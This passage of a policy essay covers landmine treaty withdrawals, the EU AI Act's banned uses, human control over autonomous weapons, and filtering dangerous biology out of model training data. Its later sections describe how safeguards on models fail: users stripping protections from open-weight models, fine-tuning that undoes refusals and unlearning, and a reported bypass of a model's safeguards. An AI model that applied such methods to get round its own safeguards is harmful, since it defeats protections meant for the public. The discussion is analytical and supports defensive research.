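| Poland | 2012 | June 25, 2025 (lower house) | February 20, 2026 |

The four ministers said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown considerably, and that their armies needed more freedom to choose how to defend the alliance's eastern edge. They promised to keep obeying the laws of war, including the rules that protect civilians. Finland's prime minister, Petteri Orpo, said that his country faced no immediate threat but had to prepare for a long-term one. The war in Ukraine had also shown how much mines can slow an infantry attack, and that Russia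 would use them whatever its neighbours did.

The treaty's defenders replied that mines would do little for these countries' security. A 1996 review of 26 conflicts by the International Committee of the Red Cross found that mines had rarely decided the outcome. Defenders added that drones, artillery and anti-vehicle mines, all of which the treaty allows, could serve much of the same purpose, and that a mined border endangers the people who live near it. They also argued that governments wrote the treaty for wartime, and that it protects nobody if members leave when war looks possible. Norway, a NATO member that also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty.

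The military argument is closer than either side suggests. Mines seldom decide a war, but they can delay an attacker for days, and a small country waiting for its allies needs that time. But the governments that left gave little public evidence that the permitted weapons could not cause the same delay, and Norway's decision to stay suggests that the answer was not obvious. The case against leaving is stronger on the question of rules, because the treaty was supposed to restrain the five governments in exactly the situation they cited as their reason to leave.

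### Ukraine and the exit clause

Ukraine joined the treaty in 2005 but never finished destroying the millions of mines it had inherited from the Soviet Union. Human Rights Watch reported that Ukrainian forces had scattered such mines around the Russian-held city of Izium in 2022. In November 2024 the Biden administration agreed to supply American mines that stop working when their batteries run down. On June 29, 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty, arguing that Russia had never joined and was using mines without restraint.

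A member can normally leave the treaty on six months' notice, but if it is at war when the six months end, it remains a member until the war is over. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore announced that it was suspending the treaty instead of leaving. Several other members objected that the treaty does not allow suspension.

The clause is meant to keep the rule in force when soldiers most want to break it. It also gives a country that fears war a reason to withdraw early, because it cannot withdraw once fighting has begun. Finland faced no immediate threat and could still withdraw in an orderly way, unlike Ukraine.

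### Weapons that a country can make again

The five governments could reverse their decision because mines are easy to make. Poland's state-owned manufacturer, Belma, had kept producing anti-vehicle mines, so it still had the factory and the workers. In December 2025 Polish officials said that Belma would start making anti-personnel mines once the withdrawal took effect, and the company planned to raise its total output about tenfold within a year. By abstaining, Poland had lost its old stockpile and some money. Ukraine would need years and many billions of dollars to regain nuclear weapons, and Horbulin thinks it would lose the foreign support on which its defence depends if it tried. Regaining mines takes months, so a country can give them up, watch its neighbour and change its mind, if it notices the danger early enough and can still legally leave the treaty.

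The same five countries have stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They evidently trust their allies to deter a nuclear attack on them, since an American submarine can retaliate from thousands of kilometres away. But slowing an invasion in its first days takes weapons already near the border, and a promise of help can't replace them before allied troops arrive.

Some of those troops are already in the Baltic states, whose withdrawal from the Ottawa Treaty has complicated the troops' work. Germany is stationing a brigade in Lithuania, Canada leads the allied force in Latvia, and Britain leads the one in Estonia. Germany, Canada and Britain remain in the treaty, so their soldiers may not help lay the mines.

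## The European Union's bans on particular uses of AI

The European Union's AI Act has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. The bans don't apply to armies or intelligence services. No other major power has given up particular AI uses so clearly by law, and the EU did so without asking the United States or China to do the same. In 2026 it added to the list of bans while postponing much of the rest of the Act.

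### What Article 5 forbids

The bans are in Article 5 of the Act. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, first proposed banning only manipulative techniques, the exploitation of vulnerable groups, some social scoring and some live identification of people by police. According to *Prohibited AI Practices* (2025), the final law also banned emotion recognition, face databases, biometric categorisation and predictive policing of individuals, though with limits. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act, adding two bans on sexual images that took effect on December 2. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

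| Banned practice | Main limits and exceptions |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal or deceptive techniques | Applies only where significant harm is likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability or social or economic situation | Applies only where significant harm is likely |
| Social scoring | Applies only where the score leads to unjustified treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context |
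| Predicting that a person will commit a crime | Applies only to predictions that rely solely on profiling or personality |
| Building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras | None |
| Inferring emotions at work and in education | Medical and safety reasons |
| Using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexuality | Some police uses, and labelling of lawfully acquired data |
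| Live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public places | Searches for certain victims and suspects, and serious threats |
| Making realistic sexual images of an identifiable person without consent | Developers may sell general image tools that have adequate safeguards |
| Making child sexual abuse material | The same, plus authorised police work and safety testing |

A welfare agency would break the EU's ban on social scoring if it rated claimants using unrelated personal data such as origin or race, according to BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police*. A bank can still count missed loan payments against a borrower, because the data is relevant and the treatment is proportionate.

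*Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of a banned use in which a call centre detects anger in its employees through webcams and voice recognition. A system that monitors students' attention is also illegal. The call centre may still analyse its customers' voices, because the customers are not at work.

Police may not use live facial recognition to scan a shopping street for shoplifters. They may use it to look for an abducted child, to prevent a terrorist attack, or to find a suspect in certain serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A judge or independent authority must approve each use, though in an emergency the police can begin first and apply within 24 hours. They can't make a decision that harms someone's legal position based only on a match. A country must also pass its own law before its police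 can use any of these exceptions.

A company that breaks one of the bans risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the fine could reach €700 million.

### Banning the use and keeping the model

Article 5 restricts the sale and use of certain AI systems but does not limit what models can do. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A European laboratory can therefore build a system that infers employees' emotions, as long as nobody sells or uses it for that purpose in the EU. The ban on live facial recognition covers only police use, so companies may sell these systems as well as build them. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus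 analysis* (2026) that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits at home.

Like other rules on use, the bans largely avoid the problem of separability. A general-purpose model that can describe a video can probably also guess whether someone in it is angry. The EU bans employers from using that ability to monitor staff, but it doesn't require the developer to remove it. So in the earlier two-country model, s, the value of the other abilities a country loses by abstaining, is close to zero.

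The new bans on sexual images come closest to regulating the model itself. An image generator that can draw the human body and copy a face from a photograph can combine the two. Under the amending law, the ban should not stop developers from building the technical ability to generate images. But if a system could foreseeably produce the forbidden images, its developer must take reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. These could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, and filtering requests and outputs. Someone who uses the same generator for lawful pictures does not break the ban, even if its safeguards are poor.

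Open-weight models are harder to fit into this rule. The law takes into account what a user could do without significant technical modification, and which corrections are reasonable depends partly on how the developer released the model. A skilled user who removes the safeguards at home may therefore get forbidden pictures from a model that its developer sold legally. The user would be breaking the law, but catching one user would be much harder for regulators than inspecting a company.

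### Who is exempt

Article 2 exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The exemption depends on the purpose, so it can cover a private contractor as well as an army. An intelligence service could run live facial recognition to protect national security without the approval that the Act requires police to get, although human rights law and national law would still apply.

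The law's exclusion of national security is weak evidence that European governments gave up what they didn't need and kept what they did, because the EU's treaties leave national security to the member countries and lawmakers had limited freedom to include it. The exceptions within Article 5 are better evidence, because the EU had the power to regulate those uses. Live facial recognition is obviously useful to the police, and its ban has the longest list of exceptions. The ban on sorting people by biometric data leaves room for law enforcement, and the ban on reading emotions covers employers and schools but not border guards. The ban on social scoring has no police exception, but few European police forces would want to use it.

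The same model explains why these bans have been stable so far. A Chinese city that scores its residents gains no advantage over Belgium, so the advantage of being the only holder (a) and the loss from being the only one without the capability (l) are both near zero. The harm (d) falls mostly on the EU's own citizens, whom employers would watch or the police would misidentify. The EU is therefore better off abstaining whatever its rivals do, and it doesn't need to inspect anyone abroad. It could also resume these uses quickly, since its companies and laboratories can keep the technology.

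The bans exempt military use, but some may still weaken the EU's strategic position by leaving its armies without a European industry to supply them. In 2022 Ukraine's defence ministry began using a face-search engine from Clearview AI, an American company that had collected billions of pictures from the internet, partly to identify dead soldiers. A European company could legally build such a database for an army alone, but with no police forces or businesses to sell to, it might never have enough customers to be worth starting.

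### Does regulation hold Europe back?

At a summit in Paris in February 2025, the American vice president, J.D. Vance, warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. The complaint is mostly about parts of the Act other than the bans, including duties on developers of general-purpose models and on "high-risk" systems, such as those that choose job applicants.

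The EU's own lawmakers provide some of the best evidence that the Act is costly. In the amending law, they concede that the compliance burden has been "heavier than expected" because technical standards were late and national authorities were slow to set up their procedures. The EU therefore postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for products, according to ComplexDiscovery's *EU rewrites the AI Act's clock and bans nudification tools* (2026). In her *State of the Union 2026 Address*, Commission president von der Leyen (2026) put the saving from twelve such simplification packages at around €17 billion a year. That is only about 0.1% of the EU's economic output, and AI accounts for only part of the saving. But the estimate covers paperwork and leaves out products that companies never launched because they couldn't tell whether the products were legal.

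Abiri (2025), by contrast, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that technical leads in AI disappear too quickly to be worth sacrificing safety for. He cites the gap between American and Chinese systems, which shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules help companies by reducing uncertainty, and that strict environmental standards helped create carmakers such as Tesla and BYD.

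Abiri's first argument is more useful to the United States than to Europe. It suggests that the United States gains little by deregulating to stay ahead, but Europe is behind and wants to know whether its rules make catching up harder. His second argument has some support from a review he cites, which found that environmental rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. But as he acknowledges, much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns the environment. A carmaker with a clear emissions limit can design an engine to meet it, whereas AI companies in Europe were preparing to follow standards that didn't exist yet, so the Act may well have created some of the uncertainty that Abiri thinks regulation removes.

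Neither side's evidence shows that the bans themselves are expensive. They do cost companies that sell emotion recognition to employers or collect facial images from the internet, but developers don't train frontier models to sell social scoring. When the EU came under pressure to cut costs, it delayed the high-risk duties, kept all eight existing bans and added two. EDRi thinks the amending law weakened the Act overall and that lawmakers rushed the new bans. Even so, the decision to keep and add bans suggests that most companies were not complaining about them.

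Europe also has bigger economic handicaps than the Act. Mega-deals made up about 73% of the value of global AI investment, according to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), so a company that can't raise billions at once is at a serious disadvantage. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known model developer, is valued at about €21 billion, while Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May 2026, before it went public. Von der Leyen blamed fragmented capital, networks and purchasing power, and energy prices too high for an industrial power. More than 80 gigawatts of renewable energy came online in the EU last year, but six times as much is waiting for a grid connection. This affects AI directly because data centres need a great deal of electricity.

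Demand is weak too. Only 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to 虎嗅网's *造，还是投降？* (2026), a Chinese article about an essay by Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch. One of Mistral's own customers had recently replaced its models with Chinese open-weight ones running on European servers, and halved its costs. The AI Act also applies to foreign developers who sell in the EU, so it probably doesn't explain that decision. It may still hurt European companies more than foreign ones, because an American company can launch at home first and deal with Europe's rules once it is large. From the evidence, I think this disadvantage matters less than money, energy and a market split between 27 countries.

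### Refusing what others build

In the same speech, von der Leyen said that Europe didn't need to develop frontier technology to get the most value from it. A year earlier, the Commission had maintained that European AI was essential to the continent's independence (Soares and Jahangir, 2026, *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech Ambitions*). Mensch titled his reply "Build or surrender".

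Like any country that buys its AI, the EU can ban particular uses of foreign models at home but cannot control what their developers build. The AI Act covers any developer that sells AI in the EU, and companies elsewhere if people in the EU use what their systems produce. Fines based on worldwide turnover give foreign companies a reason to comply.

Von der Leyen also wants to "pace the frontier", beginning with talks between the leading American developers about the risks of their models. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, told Soares and Jahangir that the EU still had no credible answer to what it would do if nobody could show that a system would stay under human control. Nicole Lemke, a researcher at the think tank interface, said that Europe needs enough technical depth in models and hardware to keep its advantages in applying AI. Europe needs some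 of the same depth to enforce its bans, because a regulator can't judge whether an image generator's safeguards are adequate without people who understand how such systems work and how users get round the safeguards.

The EU also can't be sure of keeping the capabilities it wants. When the US government suspended Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June, its order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Anthropic therefore cut off all its users (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The EU's most senior digital official, Roberto Viola, went to Washington to sign an agreement on AI supply chains. His main request was a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, which he did not get.

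Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears*, thinks Europeans are too worried about a "kill switch". In his account, American officials were reacting hastily to a report that someone had bypassed the model's safeguards, and export controls were the only tool they had. Deliberately cutting off allies would hurt some of America's most profitable companies. That is a good reason to doubt that Washington will do it often, but a hospital that loses a model for 18 days suffers the same harm whether or not anyone intended it. Caffarra (2026), in *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, questions the assumption that losing frontier models would be fatal, and objects to accepting almost any terms for access. Chinese open-weight models are a partial substitute, though their developers still decide what the next version can do and how it is licensed.

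Dependence could also make future bans harder to keep. American companies lose little revenue when the EU forbids social scoring or emotion recognition in schools, so they have little reason to ask Washington to intervene. They would have more reason if the EU banned something that earns them billions, and a government that had already cut off Europe's access once could threaten to do it again.

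## Keeping humans in control of the use of force

The EU's bans do not apply to armies. The military restraint that governments have discussed most is a rule that a human decides when to use force. A country that accepts this rule no longer lets a machine select and attack a target on its own, but it keeps nearly all the abilities behind such an attack. Its drones can still recognise a tank, follow it and navigate without satellite signals, and its software can still plan a raid or recommend targets to an officer. As with the EU's bans, s in the two-country model is therefore close to zero.

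Autonomous weapons, in the United Nations definition quoted by the legal news service Jurist, identify, select and engage targets without human intervention. Some are old, including landmines, which meet the definition crudely. Since 1980 the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that can detect an incoming missile and shoot it down without further orders once the crew has switched it to automatic. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it finds an enemy radar, then dives into it. Governments already use such weapons, so they are arguing about how much further to go, and few want to give up automatic defences against missiles.

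### Why speed makes restraint costlier

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States, so a president might have only minutes to respond. But a country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can wait and retaliate afterwards. It gains almost nothing from a machine that decides in seconds, and a mistake would be catastrophic. In September 1983 Soviet satellites showed five American missiles on their way, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. For such a country, d, the harm of holding the capability, is far greater than a or l, so it should keep humans in charge of nuclear launch whatever its rivals do. A state whose missiles might not survive a first strike has more reason to automate.

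A major military operation, such as an invasion or a bombing campaign, usually takes days or weeks to prepare, so waiting an hour for a head of government to approve it makes little difference. Once the operation starts, though, its commanders face thousands of smaller decisions, some too urgent to wait for a meeting.

Defending a ship is the clearest example. A radar 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at five metres from about 28 kilometres away. The missile arrives in about 90 seconds if it travels at 300 metres per second, and in 28 seconds at 1,000 metres per second. If an operator needs ten seconds to approve each shot, he can stop at most nine of the slower missiles or two of the faster ones, even if every shot hits instantly, so an enemy who knows this will fire more.

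In Ukraine, communication has been as much of a problem as speed. Pilots steer attack drones by radio, and jamming can cut the link in the last few hundred metres of the flight. Engineers on both sides have responded with software that locks on to a target the pilot has chosen and completes the attack without further control. They have also built drones that trail a fibre-optic control cable, which jammers can't block. The cable keeps the pilot in control without the software, but it limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

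So a and l both grow as the decisions get smaller and faster. The harm from one mistake shrinks, because a drone that misidentifies a truck kills far fewer people than a mistaken nuclear launch would. But there are many more decisions, and if both sides' machines respond to each other within seconds, a small clash could grow before any officer understands it.

The rule also depends on what counts as a human decision. A captain who sets the Phalanx to fire automatically for ten minutes at anything approaching at missile speed has decided when to shoot and at what kind of object, but not at which one. A person who approves every target may exercise even less judgment. In 2003 American Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy jet, killing three airmen. The crews were authorized to hold fire, but they had little time and had learned to trust the system's identification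 of its targets. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported that Israeli officers had spent about 20 seconds reviewing each person in Gaza whom an AI system had marked as a militant. The Israeli military denied that a machine had identified its targets.

### What Washington and Beijing have promised

When President Biden met Xi Jinping in Lima on November 16, 2024, the White House announced that both leaders had affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese government's summary repeated the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made similar pledges in 2022.

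The statement is short, and neither government defined human control or offered a way to check it. The promise covers the decision to launch but not the systems that inform that decision, such as software that judges whether a radar signal is a missile. If Petrov's screen had shown only a computer's conclusion that an attack was under way, a human would still have made the decision, but with less reason to doubt the computer.

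The second understanding is broader and less certain. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, announced it on CNBC on November 20, 2026, a day after President Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", and in the same sentence that "the SI should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's preferred term for AI. In September, the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term too (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*).

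Bessent's sentence contains two different rules. A rule that humans must take part in any military decision would cover a drone choosing between two trucks, while a rule that machines may not act alone in major actions would not. Later in the interview Bessent returned to the narrower rule, saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Either country would give up very little by making that promise, since neither is likely to let software start a war.

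The Chinese account is different again. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate more about the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view, reports no agreement on it, and does not mention military decisions. The summary may have omitted something the leaders discussed, but it contains no Chinese commitment on weapons.

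Bessent did not mention any way to check compliance. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the arrangement would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*). The leaders are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where they could publish a joint text. The two countries also have a separate forum for AI, the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*).

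China's earlier definition of the weapons it would ban suggests how much a promise of human involvement could permit. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, China described such a weapon as lethal, free of human control throughout its task, impossible to switch off, indiscriminate, and able to learn and extend its own abilities. Hardly any army would want a weapon that meets this definition, and any weapon that can be switched off falls outside it.

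### What American policy allows

The Defense Department's main rules on autonomy in weapons are in Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. The directive requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the situation. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a human to approve each attack.

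The directive requires senior officials to review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before the military fields it. The weapon must also pass realistic tests. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or ship against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle, provided these systems do not target people. The deputy secretary can waive the review for an urgent military need. The directive makes building autonomous weapons slower and safer, but it does not ban them.

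The department's recent decisions point towards more autonomy. It asked Congress for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in its 2026 budget. *UN talks fail to agree rules for 'killer robots'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it set up an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026. None of this conflicts with the narrower of Bessent's two rules.

### Six days in Geneva

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement to which countries add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. They met in Geneva from November 16 to 21, 2026, for a review conference, held every few years. Supporters of binding rules hoped to leave with a mandate to negotiate a treaty.

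In October, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations on AI weapons in 2027 to produce a draft protocol. Elmer Schialer, a Peruvian ambassador who was to chair a committee at the conference on the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, also reported that 163 countries voted for a United Nations resolution on October 29, which he took as evidence of broad support for controls on AI weapons. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported or were open to negotiating a binding agreement.

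On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda. It also kept out observers, including the European Union, and the delegates had to carry on informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc, two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel had also resisted binding rules. France wanted a document with some binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" that need not be a binding protocol.

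Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate", so the conference's members agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). A group of government experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028. The members will decide afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework, and Russia or the United States could block the protocol then too. A Brazilian diplomat said that Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had wanted binding rules within a year, said it regretted the outcome.

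Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. Those laws forbid attacks that fail to distinguish soldiers from civilians, whether a person or a machine carries them out. But the dispute is over how much a commander must know about each target before sending a machine to look for it, and the laws give little guidance on that. Most governments at the conference thought the laws were not designed for automated targeting.

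The disagreement largely reflects how much each country would lose by renouncing the weapons. Ireland and New Zealand would lose little, because they are unlikely to build them in large numbers. By contrast, South Korea faces a large hostile army across a narrow border, Israel and Turkey export military drones, and the United States and Russia expect to fight enemies who jam their signals. The supporters could write a treaty outside the convention, as Canada and its partners did with landmines, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably not join.

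### The ban on blinding lasers

Several of these powers accepted a ban under the same convention in 1995. In the 1980s and early 1990s armies were developing portable lasers that could damage soldiers' eyes. Sweden and the Red Cross campaigned against them. The United States resisted at first, then changed its position in September 1995 and cancelled a laser weapon it was about to give its troops. China had been advertising one for export. In October the convention's members adopted a protocol that forbids using or transferring lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently.

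Blinding lasers were easier to limit, probably most of all because they had little military value. A soldier who can aim a beam at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him instead. Few armies had bought the weapons, so few had to destroy any or retrain their troops. The rule was also narrow. Armies kept the lasers that measure distances and guide bombs, and the protocol excuses blindness that these cause by accident. They could also use weaker beams that dazzled people without destroying their sight. Finally, permanent blindness is an injury that doctors can recognise, and it horrified the public.

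The protocol on blinding laser weapons has no inspectors. A laser rangefinder can blind someone who looks into it, so the difference between a permitted laser and a banned one lies partly in the designer's purpose, as it does for defensive and offensive work on germs. Even so, no army has fielded the banned weapons on a large scale. The members trusted each other because a country would have gained so little by cheating.

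Autonomy is just as hard to check and has much greater military value. It is a feature that engineers can add to almost any drone, missile or ship. Its value also rises as jamming improves, so a country that gave it up in 2026 would be forgoing more by 2030.

### The Pentagon refuses its supplier's limits

A supplier can also propose restraint to a state. In July 2025 the Defense Department gave Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, and its Claude models came into use on classified networks. Anthropic's terms ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involved. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use".

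After weeks of argument, Hegseth gave Anthropic until February 27 to drop its limits. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused. He accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be vital to national defence, but thought today's models were too unreliable for them and offered to help with research to improve reliability. On surveillance, he argued that AI could combine scattered, legally bought data into a full picture of a person's life, which the law had not foreseen.

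The department replied that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal and that it did not want to use AI in weapons without human involvement. But it objected to the clause because it believed a private company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces may carry out. It also argued that a commander can't safely depend on software whose maker might dispute his orders during a war.

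About an hour before the deadline, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. After the deadline passed, Hegseth announced that the department would label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation normally associated with foreign adversaries. Anthropic sued. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington refused to suspend a related designation.

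Within hours of the deadline, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department and said its models would not direct autonomous weapons. But the contract language it published forbade this only where the law, regulations or department policy requires human control. The department can rewrite its policy, and Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a human to approve each attack.

The government had turned down a limit on something it said it did not intend to do. The department may have wanted to keep the option for later, expecting models to become reliable enough for autonomous weapons or China to use them first. It also had a serious argument that the decision belonged to the government, because an elected government, unlike a company, answers to voters for how it fights. Amodei and Hegseth seem to have disagreed less about autonomous weapons than about who should judge when they are ready.

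Anthropic's refusal hurt the company but did not make the United States give up any capability, because the government found another supplier the same day. If every leading developer had insisted on the same two limits, the government would have had to choose between accepting them and using weaker models. The department gave itself six months to phase out Claude, which suggests that losing even one supplier was inconvenient.

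### Can anyone check a promise about decisions?

Perhaps the most common objection to rules on autonomous weapons is that nobody could verify them. Two drones from the same factory can have the same camera, processor and explosive, but one sends its operator a picture and waits for approval before attacking, while the other attacks without waiting. The difference may be a single setting, so an inspector who takes both apart finds identical hardware. Inspecting the software shows only what it did that day, since an update can change it overnight. It also shows how the drone recognises its targets, and therefore how to fool it, so a government has good reason to refuse inspection. The trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe, that inspections used to check compliance can also be used to spy, is unusually severe for these weapons.

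Armies also learn about each other's weapons in other ways. Russian and Ukrainian engineers study the drones that fall on their side of the front. A drone that keeps attacking moving vehicles under heavy jamming, without a control cable, is probably steering itself in the final approach, and its memory may contain the software it uses to do this. A ship that fires at ten targets in two seconds can't have waited for a human to approve each one. But this evidence is available only after a weapon has been used, and it can't show whether a drone's pilot chose the target before the signal failed.

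In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann proposed a more formal method in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. Each weapon would record what its operator saw and when the operator gave the order. The army would keep the record secret but deposit a short code computed from it, which would no longer match if anyone altered the record. After a suspicious attack, investigators could ask for the record and compare it with the code. This would protect military secrets much better than opening the software to inspection. The method would work best for governments that wanted to prove their innocence. It would not reveal weapons that a government had never registered, and a government at war could refuse to hand over the record.

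The Red Cross would ban autonomous weapons that target people and restrict the others to certain kinds of target, and to limited areas and periods. Outsiders could detect some violations of such a rule from their results. For example, if autonomous weapons could attack only military equipment, a drone strike that killed a group of soldiers in an open field would be evidence of a breach, but only once someone had established that the drone had no operator.

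Another reply is that the threat of retaliation can deter cheating even though cheating is easy. A country that abstains keeps the sensors, aircraft and software, so it can respond in kind soon after it notices a violation. In the two-country model, an agreement holds if fa < d − s, where f is the fraction of the period during which only the cheat has the capability. Suppose a war lasts a year, the victim takes two weeks to respond and s is zero. Then f is about 1/26, and cheating pays only if the advantage is more than 26 times the harm. If a surprise attack by thousands of drones could decide the war on its first day, f is close to 1, and the agreement fails once the advantage exceeds the harm.

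The two-week response also assumes that the victim has working autonomous software. An army can safely turn on such software only after testing it against realistic targets and jamming and training officers to use it. A country that had also given up testing would need much longer than two weeks. Continued testing would make it safer, but its rivals would have trouble telling its precautions from preparations to cheat.

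## Training models without dangerous biological knowledge

In biology, researchers have tried to leave the dangerous capability out of the model, whereas a rule that keeps humans in charge of weapons does not change the AI itself. They worry that a general-purpose model could help people with little training make a pathogen. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule this out through testing.

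Much of what such people lack is specialised knowledge, and the texts that contain it are a small part of the internet. If developers removed those texts before training, they might get a model that writes software and does mathematics as well as before but knows little about dangerous biology. The loss of other abilities, s in the two-country model, would be small. Several teams have tested this since 2025 on models much smaller than commercial ones.

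### How developers filter training data

A modern training set is too large for people to read, so software has to decide what to remove. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) describe one method in detail in *Deep Ignorance*. They work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). For safety, they avoided the dangerous material itself and filtered harmless biology that tends to accompany dangerous knowledge.

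EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* describes a way to filter dangerous biological knowledge out of a model's training data. The researchers first used a language model to extract about 6,000 characteristic terms from 24,453 documents on the subject. A simple program then searched more than 400 million training documents for those terms and passed about nine in ten without further checks. Documents containing two or more terms could go to a classifier, a small model that sorts texts by subject, so that harmless documents using the same terms could be kept. Finally, the researchers trained a new model from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power that training did.

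A stricter filter catches more dangerous text but also discards more useful text. The strictest version skipped the classifier and removed every document the word search flagged, about 8% of the pretraining data. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Data Filtering* that when the classifier caught 98% of the relevant documents, more than half of the documents it flagged were irrelevant.

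Developers can also filter individual tokens, which are words or parts of words, as Rathi and Radford (2026) do in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*. A model can then learn from an article about water-saving farms without learning from its sentence about food poisoning.

### Refusing, forgetting and never learning

Companies usually protect their chatbots by training them to refuse dangerous requests and by running classifiers that screen questions and answers. Both methods leave the knowledge in the model's weights. The classifiers also work only while they are switched on. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its bioweapon classifiers had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*). Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without classifiers.

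Researchers have also tried to make a trained model forget a subject, which is called unlearning. One common method scrambles the model's internal representation of the subject and is meant to preserve everything else. The model then does badly on tests of that subject, but the knowledge seems to remain in the model. O'Brien and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, could undo the existing methods.

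Filtering the training data is meant to leave the model with no dangerous knowledge for an attacker to recover. O'Brien argues in *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform* that a model with little enough knowledge of the subject would probably be of little help to an attacker, even if it had no working safeguards. Filtering also means the developer doesn't have to anticipate every trick that might get past a refusal.

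### A general model that never read about biothreats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, some on filtered text and some on unfiltered text. They measured what the models knew with a public multiple-choice test of biology related to weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone, and also ran a version without answer choices.

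On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores for general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension hardly changed, and they kept most of their knowledge of school and college biology.

The team then fine-tuned the models on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. They still lacked the knowledge after fine-tuning on unrelated encyclopaedia articles, but the same fine-tuning quickly undid the safeguards in the other models, so a business that adapts such a model for its own work could remove them by accident.

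Other researchers have filtered abusive language out of training data and found that the models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a small number of documents, but not general tendencies such as rudeness. If they are right, biology is one of the better candidates for abstention.

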